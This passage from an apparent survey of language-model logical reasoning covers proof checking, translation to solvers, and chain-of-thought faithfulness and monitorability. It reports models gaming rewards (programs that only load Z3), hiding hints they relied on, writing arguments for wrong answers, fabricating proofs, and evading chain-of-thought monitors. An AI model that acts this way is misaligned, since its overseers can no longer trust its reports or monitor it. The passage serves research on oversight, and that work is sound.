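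Sun and Meel's larger model, which had trained on puzzles of exactly this kind, scored 97.2% on 525 new SAT-Bench puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, both apparently without a solver. A version that trained on the same puzzles and could run code, but was not rewarded for using a solver or translating correctly, reached 83.5%. On the 1,901 unfamiliar puzzles in Enigmata, Sun and Meel's training raised the model's score from 33.9% to 59.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.9%, so the training did not make up for the model's weaknesses on other kinds of puzzle. The Claude and GPT scores also show that search-heavy problems still leave more room for improvement than short rule bases do.

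When Sun and Meel removed only the equivalence term from the reward, accuracy on SAT-Bench fell to 91.2%, and 80.6% of the formulas matched the originals, compared with 94.0% under the full reward. At least one answer in ten was therefore right even though the formula was wrong, which can easily happen with yes-or-no questions. Some of the programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to collect the reward for working code.

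## Whether a right answer comes with a valid proof

One version of Sun and Meel's model got at least one answer in ten right even though its formula misstated the puzzle. A model that reasons in English can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and most tests would give it full credit. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's extended report of April 2026 lists 33 reasoning datasets, only seven of which use a program to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

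No known algorithm can reliably judge an arbitrary proof written in English. Some researchers therefore search the model's response for the statements that the proof needs, which shows whether the reasoning is complete. Others have the model write its proof in a formal language, so a proof checker can test every step.

### Mentioning every necessary statement

McGinness and Baumgartner checked responses for completeness in the PrOntoQA study described earlier, which used problems of one to three steps. They searched each response for every item in an ordered list of the facts and rules in the problem's proof. Models phrase the same rule in many ways, so the researchers wrote 118 search patterns and reviewed 835 responses by hand.

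The table covers the simplest prompt, which contained only the problem. The percentages are shares of the questions that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Date tested | Complete reasoning | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 1% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 59.7% | 88 |
| Claude Opus | September 2024 | 77% | 316 |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 90.6% | 300 |
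| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 99% | 1,812 |
| o3 | June 2025 | 99.3% | 891 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 100% | 214 |

GPT-4 got 83% of the answers right and R1 got 94.3%, so the two models differ far more in how complete their reasoning is than in accuracy. But GPT-4 usually gave one-word answers, which contained no reasoning to score. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, its reasoning was complete for 91.7% of its right answers, although its accuracy fell to 75%. GPT-4 could therefore already write complete reasoning in 2023, and much of the apparent progress is that later models do this without being asked.

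Completeness is also a weak test. Suppose a response mentions the five statements that prove Anne is patient, in the right order, but adds halfway through that Bob is curious and must therefore be kind. The response still counts as complete, even though the added step is false. A copy of the whole rule base would also pass, since it contains every necessary statement.

Long responses are especially likely to pass. R1 generated about 16 times as many tokens as the prompt contained, so it had many chances to mention everything. Its 99% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often its right answers came with a valid proof. The true figure is probably not much lower on problems this short, because a chain of one to three identical steps offers few chances for error once all the premises are present.

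### Following a requested strategy

McGinness and Baumgartner also report a score they call faithfulness, which measures whether the necessary statements appear in the order that a requested strategy implies, not what caused the answer. Their procedure checks for the required statements in order and ignores everything else, so it would also miss an added false step.

One prompt told the models to work forwards from the facts, and another told them to work backwards from the query. For Anne, the backward order would start with the rule that teachers are patient and end with the facts about her. These are the results for the backward prompt, with the last two columns again covering only right answers:

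| Model | Right answers | Complete reasoning | Backward order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 96% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.3% | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 97.3% | 72% |
| Claude Opus | 94.7% | 96% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

GPT-4 had its highest accuracy with this prompt, yet more than half of its right answers did not follow the strategy. The instructions evidently helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model write more. The models kept to a forward order more readily, GPT-4 in 94% of its right answers and R1 in all of its own.

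A pipeline such as LAMBADA works backwards from the conclusion because its program fixes the order. By 2025, a user could get a single model to work in the same order by asking it to, at least on very short proofs. That removes one small advantage of fixed modules, though steps in the correct order can still be invalid.

### How ProofGrid checks a proof

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid is much stricter, because a proof checker tests every step. The problems use letters in place of ordinary statements, so general knowledge is little help. One example in the 2025 paper asks for a proof of "B or D" from three premises:

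1. If A, then B.
2. If not A, then C.
3. If C, then D.

To make this concrete, let A mean that Anne is at home, B that the blinds are up, C that the car is gone, and D that the drive is empty. The premises do not settle whether Anne is at home, so the proof has to consider both possibilities:

```
A or not A                  (always true)
assume A:
    B                       (premise 1 and A)
    B or D                  (from B)
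assume not A:
    C                       (premise 2 and not A)
    D                       (premise 3 and C)
    B or D                  (from D)
B or D                      (both cases lead to it)
```

The actual proof language, NDL, looks more like computer code and names the rule used in each step. The checker keeps a list of the statements available at each step: the premises, the current assumptions, and anything derived from them. It adds B to the list in the first case and removes it when that case ends. If a later line used B as an established fact, the checker would reject the proof.

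ProofGrid's proofs are harder than any in Anne's rule base, where every step applies a rule to known facts. They often need temporary assumptions, arguments by contradiction and cases within cases. A model may therefore do badly on ProofGrid and still write valid proofs about Anne.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed the language to be small enough to describe in a prompt, with worked examples. They avoided Lean because it has thousands of ready-made commands and results, so a test in Lean would partly measure how much Lean was in a model's training data.

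The hard problems use the simpler notation described earlier, in which a SAT solver tests each step and a step may cite at most five statements. The example above then takes one line, "B or D" from premises 1, 2 and 3. The solver looks for a situation in which the three premises are true and "B or D" is false. If B is false, premise 1 makes A false, premise 2 then makes C true, and premise 3 makes D true, so "B or D" is true. No such situation exists, so the step is valid. With dozens of premises, a model could get around the limit of five by first merging them into a few large statements, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou saw no model try this.

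### Errors of logic and errors of notation

In the 2025 paper, Grok 4 wrote correct proofs for 63% of the 400 simple problems, GPT-5 for 62% and R1 for 39%. On the 300 hard problems, the same models scored 51%, 40% and 14%. All these scores are from after automatic repair of common syntax errors such as unbalanced parentheses.

The extended report adds newer models and two versions of the checker, a strict one that repairs nothing and a tolerant one that repairs syntax and overlooks minor misuse of the rules. The tolerant version still rejects any conclusion that does not follow.

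| Model | Simple, strict | Simple, tolerant | Hard, strict | Hard, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 41% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 33% | 37% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 85% | 36% | 48% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 19% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 60% | 2% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% | 1% |

R1's score depends heavily on the checker. On the simple problems, it scores 21% with no repairs, 39% with the syntax repairs of the 2025 paper, and 60% with the tolerant checker. Across the 400 proofs, the tolerant checker ignored 1,971 syntax errors by R1 and only 12 by Claude Opus 4.5.

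A mistake by Gemini 2.5 Pro is typical of the errors that do not affect the argument. NDL parses "P and Q and R" as "P and (Q and R)", so the rule for extracting the left part gives P. Gemini's proof gave the result as "P and Q", so the strict checker rejected it even though the reasoning was sound. Other models left out semicolons or confused the rules for extracting the left and right parts of a statement.

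GPT-5 made an error of logic on another simple problem. It had to prove A, and one of its premises was "not C, or A". It tried to prove A in each of the two cases. The second case is A itself. In the first, it had only "not C", and the proof asserted A although no earlier step had established it. GPT-5's plan in English had the same gap, so better notation would not have fixed the proof.

The tolerant checker raised scores on the simple problems by 19 points on average. R1 gained the most, 39 points, while GPT-4o gained 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6. The two small gains make sense, because weak models seldom find a correct argument and the best models seldom make slips when writing one down. So by early 2026, the best models almost always found a valid argument for the simple problems and usually wrote it down correctly.

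It is debatable how serious the notation errors are. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare penalizing some of them to correcting the spelling in a love letter. But they also point out that the whole language fits in a few pages, resembles languages the models handle well, and comes with examples. A model that still cannot follow the language's rules has arguably failed at reasoning in a broader sense.

In a system that pairs an untrusted prover with a trusted checker, notation errors only cause delay, because the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that training the model on the language, or having it work as an agent, would probably reduce these errors. Results in formal mathematics support this view. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematical proofs, lists four systems with perfect scores as of October 29, 2026, including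 Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models with published ProofGrid scores are several generations older, so those scores probably understate what current models can do.

### What makes the hard problems hard

Notation errors account for little of the failure on the hard problems, because the simpler language has few syntax rules. The tolerant checker adds only five points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and four to GPT-5.2's. Most of the leading models' errors are steps that do not follow logically, although Grok 4 still makes many syntax errors.

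The hard set contains eight families of problems, and scores vary widely between them. The easiest family consists of chains of if-then rules, much like those in Anne's rule base, but with some rules replaced by their contrapositives. For example, "the young are curious" would become "whoever is not curious is not young". Most of the leading models did extremely well on these problems, though o3 solved only 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 55%. On one problem, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all wrote the same eight-step proof, while Vampire, a conventional theorem prover, used 16 intermediate results and an unnecessary argument by contradiction.

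This ProofGrid family is the most relevant to pipelines because its deductions resemble those that pipelines were meant to handle. The results suggest that the strongest single models can write valid formal proofs for such problems without separate modules for selection and inference. But the problems were already in logical notation, so the results do not cover formalization.

At the other extreme, every model solved less than 40% of the problems that depend on a hidden counting argument. One group of formulas in such a problem might require that at least six statements out of ten are true, while another allows at most five. The contradiction is obvious when stated in numbers, but the formulas contain only many small conditions, such as "if this statement is true, that one is false". No small group of these conditions is contradictory, so the prover has to recover the count from all of them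 together. These problems are not especially long, and some of the easy families contain larger ones.

Many conventional solvers also do poorly on problems with hidden counting, because they combine conditions a few at a time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept the problems small enough for conventional provers to solve in under 300 steps, so a solver would still have outperformed every model tested. Larger problems of this kind can be too hard for both solvers and models.

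Seventy of the problems encode the question of whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no two connected points match. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the coloring problem behind the formulas in more than a dozen of these. In one, it found four points that were all connected to each other, which would need four colors, and built its proof around them. That explanation shows a reader why the claim is true, which the formal steps alone would hardly do.

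The form of a problem also affects performance. The 2025 paper reports that even the best models do worse, especially on larger problems, when asked to "prove that if P, then Q" instead of "given P, prove Q". The two forms require essentially the same argument, but the first is apparently harder because the statement to prove is longer and more complicated.

### Right answers on other tests

High scores on answer-based tests are a poor guide to these results. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with short answers, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, DeepSeek 3.1 scores 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 91%, according to figures that Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite. On ProofGrid's simple proofs, even with the tolerant checker, GPT-4.1 scores 35%, DeepSeek 49% and Gemini 94%, so DeepSeek and Gemini are 45 points apart despite their nearly equal MATH 500 scores.

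The two tests contain different problems, so the comparison does not show that DeepSeek 3.1 reached its mathematics answers by invalid reasoning. ProofGrid cannot measure how often a right answer lacks a valid proof, because its proof-writing tasks have no separate answer. He and Roy's hand-checked proofs are more direct evidence for rule bases in English, but o3-mini's score of about 88% there does not show how many of the other 12% of questions it answered correctly.

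Another ProofGrid task shows how a few wrong steps can invalidate many proofs. The models received proofs that use given equations to transform one expression into another, and had to fill in the missing reference to the equation used at each step. GPT-5 got 98% of the steps right but only 77% of the proofs entirely right, compared with 80% and 39% for R1. Checking a few random steps of GPT-5's work would usually reveal no mistake, even though almost a quarter of its proofs contained one.

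### Proofs of claims that are false

Every problem in the main proof-writing tests has a proof, whereas the proofs that most reasoning-trained models fabricated, mentioned earlier, were for false claims of one particular kind. To illustrate, suppose a circle of lamps follows the rule that if any two neighbors are in the same state, all the lamps are on. With three lamps, all of them must be on, because three lamps in a circle cannot alternate between on and off, so two neighbors must match. With four lamps, this does not follow, because they can alternate on, off, on, off, in which case no neighbors match and the rule never applies.

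The same argument works for any odd number of lamps and fails for any even number. Logicians call the general statement the De Bruijn formula. The fabricated proofs were for even-numbered versions. They were probably easier to fabricate because the odd-numbered versions have real proofs that look similar.

The request implied that a proof existed, so a model asked to decide whether the statement was true might have done better. The 2025 paper also gives no count of the fabricated proofs. Still, the result shows a risk in relying on a single model to produce proofs on request. If a user wrongly believes that Bob is patient and asks for a proof, a fluent text that ends in "so Bob is patient" is no evidence that he is. A reader in a hurry might accept that text even though a proof checker would reject it.

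Models also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a provable problem. GPT-5.2 declared one of the hard problems invalid and gave a supposed counterexample instead of a proof. OpenAI's o3 sometimes submitted an empty proof and said the problem was too complex. Admitting this is more useful than fabricating a proof, although o3 tends to exaggerate the difficulty. It estimated that one proof would take several hundred lines, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote it in fewer than 50 steps.

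### Errors that models can recognize

The invalid steps that models write in a proof but reject on their own are often elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived a statement A from "B or A", which is like concluding that Anne is at home when all we know is that Bob or Anne is. Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A from "if A, then B" together with B.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured how often nine leading models recognize such errors. They took one invalid step from each proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed from the cited statements. This gave 928 steps, from 58 for GPT-5.2 to 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rejected all of them and rated most as trivial.

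All the steps in this experiment were invalid, so a model that always answered "no" would also have scored 100%. But the models gave correct counterexamples for their answers, which they could not have produced by rejecting every step blindly. It is still unknown how often they would reject a valid step.

Checking a whole proof is harder for them. In the 2025 paper, models judged 300 simple proofs, roughly half of which contained an error. GPT-5 judged about 86% of them correctly, R1 about 72%, and GPT-4o about 54%, which is little better than guessing. These scores are generous, because a model got full credit for rejecting a faulty proof even when it described the wrong error.

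The two results together suggest that a single model's proofs could be improved simply by having it write the whole proof and then asking it about each step separately. When judging a step, the model would have the same restricted view as the inference module in a learned-step pipeline, but it would still search for the proof itself. Formal proofs don't need this, since a SAT solver can test the same steps exactly. It would be more useful for proofs in English, where no such program exists, but the ProofGrid experiment used only formal steps and would have to be repeated with ordinary sentences.

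## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Someone who oversees an AI system may want to know both whether a conclusion is right and why the system gave it. A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever produced the proof. To show why the system gave the conclusion, the written reasoning must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer.

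Suppose the file with Anne's rule base also contains a stray line, "answer key: true". A model could take its answer from that line and then write out the three correct steps from Anne's youth to her patience. A proof checker would accept the proof, and it would be good enough for a user who only wants to know whether Anne is patient. But it would mislead a manager about what the model can do if the manager is deciding whether to give it a thousand more rule bases without answer keys.

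### Planted hints

In 2025, Anthropic ran a very similar test on two reasoning-trained models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, checked that the models used them, and then looked at whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Some hints were right and some were wrong. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, another was fake metadata containing the answer, and a third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and could use the answer if it wished.

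Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 39%. For the group that included the unauthorized-access hint, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

The researchers thought that a model might mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on hard math and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The rate at which it mentioned hints first rose, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then leveled off at 28% and 20%.

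In another experiment, models earned rewards for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. They learned to do this in over 99% of cases. In most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. If the questions had been about a rule base, a proof checker would have rejected those arguments, because no valid proof leads to a wrong answer from consistent premises. But the checker could not have detected a model that followed a correct hint and then wrote a sound proof.

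Reasoning-trained models still do better than their predecessors. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test with questions from a general knowledge exam. R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1's scores on the two tests, 39% and 59%, are far apart, so the percentages probably depend a lot on the choice of hints and on how strictly someone judges whether a text relies on one.

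The kind of hint matters on logic puzzles too. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these tests, reports that Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with what the model derives, which gives it something to discuss, while a helpful hint agrees with the derivation. R1 may also have solved some of the puzzles without needing the helpful hint, in which case leaving it out was not unfaithful.

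*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. One sign is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions. If a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, it probably fitted its arguments to an answer it had already reached. Reasoning-trained models were also generally more faithful in this study, but not entirely faithful.

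### Models trained on reasoning about the wrong maze

Hint experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out a cause of the answer, but not whether the steps it includes helped to produce that answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this second question in *Beyond Semantics* using mazes, because a program can check reasoning about a maze exactly.

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model has to give a path from the start to the goal. The reasoning in the training data came from A*, a standard search program. A* gives every cell n that it could explore next a score,

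f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It then explores the cell with the lowest score and repeats this until it reaches the goal. A written record of the search, called a trace, lists each cell when A* adds it to the list of candidates and again when A* has finished with it. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker replays a trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall or leads to a different path from the one the model gave.

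Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models received only mazes and solutions, while others also received the correct trace before each solution. The rest received swapped traces, which had the right form but described the search of a different maze. They then trained the models that wrote traces further, using the reinforcement learning method used for R1 and rewarding correct solutions. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model was trained on. The share of valid traces covers only the mazes the model solved.

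| Type of maze | Traces in training | Solved | Valid traces | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid traces after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

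On the mazes without loops, writing a trace raised the share solved from 10% to about 80%, and it made little difference whether the trace matched the maze. On the mazes with loops, the models trained on irrelevant traces did much better than those trained on matching ones. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping most or all of them brought it back to the original level or higher.

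Reinforcement learning improved the solutions in every case. Of the two models with correct traces, one kept nearly the same trace validity, while the other's fell by roughly half. More than half of the second model's correct solutions then came with an invalid trace. This is direct evidence that rewarding only answers can improve them while making the reasoning worse.

It is harder to know how far this applies to R1. The maze models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and the ones with swapped traces were deliberately trained to write irrelevant text. R1 started from a model that had already learned how people use English to reason. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, on the mazes, but they warn that its unknown earlier training makes the results hard to interpret. The experiments show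 that text can help a model without describing how it solves the problem, but not how often this happens in a model like R1.

### The dispute over what the text does

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking", because the words suggest that it shows how the model works. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay, describes the dispute that followed. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the maze study, compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory. He hypothesizes that the extra words make the model more likely to retrieve something close to the right answer from what it learned in training, and that they need not describe any steps.

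Quanta Magazine cites two further findings that fit this view. In a 2024 study, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of open reasoning-trained models, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The second finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a step can accurately record something the model did without changing the answer. For example, if R1 checks whether Bob is relevant to Anne's patience and finds that he isn't, deleting that passage would leave the answer unchanged.

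Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons "like a human would" and that anyone could read the chain of thought behind its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI actually released a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of thought of their leading models private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on them. Bubeck also thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it.

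For a mathematical proof, it is reasonable to care only about the result, because other people can check it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. She wants right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust these systems, including in fields where nobody can easily verify the result.

### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

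Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, so the models had little need to write down their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why they may have to on harder tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to pass through the text at some point. This may be why GPT-5.4 did so much worse on Zheng and colleagues' deduction problems with its reasoning turned off.

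Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on harder tasks, where a model has to write down some of its reasoning, people may be unable to understand it and other relevant reasoning may remain unwritten. On easier tasks, the model doesn't have to write its reasoning down, so overseers depend on its tendency to do so anyway, which is less reliable.

Many overseers also need less than a fully faithful account. They use monitors, usually other language models, to read a system's actions and chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for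 the answer, and treats faithfulness separately. By those two measures, the valid proof of Anne's patience would get full marks even if the model had copied the answer from the key.

Monitoring models' chains of thought has worked fairly well in practice. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have often written down their intentions, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reading chains of thought was substantially more effective than looking only at actions and final outputs in almost every setting it studied. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

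The phrase "Let's hack" in a model's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious is much less informative, particularly when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

### How monitoring became harder in 2026

The case for monitoring weakened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this poor control as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text will have trouble keeping information out of it. By September, safety researchers were arguing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written Korbak's 2025 paper, which asked developers to publish evaluations of how well people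 can monitor their models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), which Pachocki co-authored, studied how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what the chain contains. Models can do more without one when the base model, before any reasoning training, is better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The study calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

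If that is right, the problem comes from general progress, not from a mistake developers could stop making. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence linking better text prediction to unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

AISI's tests of new models gave similar results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were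 also better than earlier ones at evading monitors in AISI's tests.

Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes texts that leave out the relevant information, texts that are unreadable, and clear texts that the monitor misjudges. Omission is the most serious of these, because no monitor can make up for it. Training models explicitly to write more informative chains of thought improved monitoring and made the text more faithful. It is unclear whether these gains would survive further training.

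Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought directly, even for using valid steps, might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. The model could learn to write steps that look good regardless of what led it to the answer. This complicates using a proof checker to reward valid proofs. Rewarding a separate proof that the model writes after its chain of thought would probably be safer, although rewarding the final output can also affect the reasoning before it.

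Little has changed for short deductions. GPT-4's one-word answers to PrOntoQA questions showed that models never had to write much to solve them. The 2025 models write out nearly complete reasoning on the same questions, but this is weak evidence that they used that reasoning to reach their answers.

### Splitting a question into parts

The designers of learned-step pipelines hoped to make reasoning more faithful by restricting what each module receives. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea at Anthropic on 1,200 general-knowledge multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways of using a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

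In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in turn, all in a single text. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it can ask when each band formed. In the third method, called factored decomposition, the model also writes subquestions, but a fresh copy of the model answers each one without access to the original question. The model then uses those answers to answer the original question.

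To test whether the answers depended on the reasoning, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never found this suggestion mentioned in the model's stated reasoning, so a model that relied on that reasoning should have resisted the suggestion.

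| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. But the answers depended much more on the written steps, and the wrong suggestion did less than half as much damage. Answering the subquestions in a single text did well on the test with inserted mistakes but worst on the test with the wrong suggestion. The protection against outside influence therefore seems to come from answering the subquestions separately, not from the question-and-answer format alone.

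These results come from one 2023 model, and there is reason to expect different ones from a reasoning-trained model, which often notices and corrects errors. In the test with inserted mistakes, a model that corrected the mistake would keep its original answer and seem to have ignored its reasoning, even if the text accurately recorded the correction. The test with a wrong suggestion doesn't have this flaw.

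The copy of the model that writes the subquestions receives the whole question, so it can steer the result towards a guess, much as a pipeline's selection module can. The risk is greater with a model that can solve a 40-minute problem before it writes anything. Separating the modules should still help against influences that come in with the question, such as a hint, because it can keep them from some modules. It should help less against a guess by the module that plans the work.

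### What a proof can reveal about a system's aims

Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose suppliers. Under the system's rules, a supplier is eligible if it is certified and can deliver within a week. The system picks a firm called Northfield and gives a valid proof that Northfield is eligible. Three other firms may be eligible too, and the proof doesn't show why the system preferred Northfield. The reason could be Northfield's price, a habit from training, or an instruction hidden in Northfield's brochure.

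If the company wants the cheapest eligible supplier and the rule base contains all the prices, it can also require a proof that no other eligible firm charges less. Unless two firms tie, only one choice can pass, so the system's reasons for choosing it hardly matter. A proof can therefore make up for not knowing a system's aims when everyone accepts the premises and the question has a single right answer. When several answers are acceptable, or the system also chooses which facts go into the rule base, its aims can affect the outcome even if every step is valid.

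A proof can occasionally show an overseer what information the system had access to, such as when it cites a competitor's confidential price. But a proof that doesn't cite the price is no evidence that the system ignored it, because the system could have used the price without mentioning it, as the models in Anthropic's test did with hints.

A chain of thought is less exact than a proof, but it can contain direct evidence of what a system is trying to do, such as a remark like "Let's hack", which would not appear in a formal derivation. An overseer who replaced the chain of thought with a checked proof would be more certain of the conclusion but would know less about the system that reached it. A model can write a chain of thought first and a formal proof afterwards, but outside overseers can read both only if the developer makes the raw chain of thought available.

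## What a proof check leaves open, and where pipelines are still used

A proof checker can't verify that formal statements mean the same thing as the text they came from. This is a risk for both solver-backed pipelines and single models that write formal proofs. Learned-step pipelines avoid it by keeping their premises in English, but their steps are harder to check.

### Two bad translations of Anne's rule base

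According to rule 5 in Anne's rule base, whoever is curious and kind is a teacher. Suppose the translator writes "or" instead of "and":

```
Curious(x) ∨ Kind(x) → Teacher(x)
```

Bob is curious, so the solver derives that he is a teacher and then that he is patient. Lean would also accept the proof, `s6 Bob (s5 Bob (Or.inl s3))`, where `Or.inl` picks the first of the two alternatives. Every step is valid, but the right answer is "unknown", because nothing in the English text shows that Bob is kind.

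The same mistake doesn't affect the query about Anne. She is both curious and kind, so the solver still returns "true", and a test that included only this query would count the translation as a success.

Suppose the translator gets rule 5 right but writes "Teacher" there and "IsTeacher" in the rule that teachers are patient. The solver treats the two names as unrelated, as with "Quiet" and "Quite" in the Logic-LM example. It derives that Anne is a teacher but can't apply the second rule, so it returns "unknown" for the true conclusion that she is patient. This mistake is usually less dangerous because the user gets no proof of anything false. Under the closed-world assumption, however, the solver would answer that Anne is not patient.

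### Right answers from wrong translations

Wang and colleagues use two measures to locate a pipeline's errors. The execution rate R is the share of translations that the solver accepts, and the execution accuracy A is the share of those that lead to the right answer. They replace each failed translation with a random guess among k options, so overall accuracy is about

R·A + (1 − R)/k.

With R at 80%, A at 95% and three options, that comes to 82.7%. The two measures separate bad notation from other errors, but neither shows that a translation has the right meaning. The "or" version of rule 5 runs and gives the right answer about Anne, so it raises both the execution rate and the execution accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

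*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found 260 such cases among 950 translations that language models had written for 197 problems. Each of the 260 gave the expected result but was not equivalent to the problem's reference translation. As in Sun and Meel's training, Z3 tested each translation for equivalence to its reference. For Anne's rule base, Z3 would find a person who is curious but neither kind nor a teacher. That person fits the correct rule but violates the "or" version, so the two are not equivalent.

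That is 27%, but it isn't an estimate of how often translations go wrong in ordinary use, because the collection excludes translations that did not run, and a translation can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable reading of the text.

### Ways to catch a bad translation

The most intuitive remedy is to have a language model turn the logic back into English and compare the result with the original. This should catch the "or" in rule 5. It would probably miss the two names for teachers, because "Teacher" and "IsTeacher" both come back as "is a teacher". The model may also turn an odd formula into a sensible sentence with a different meaning.

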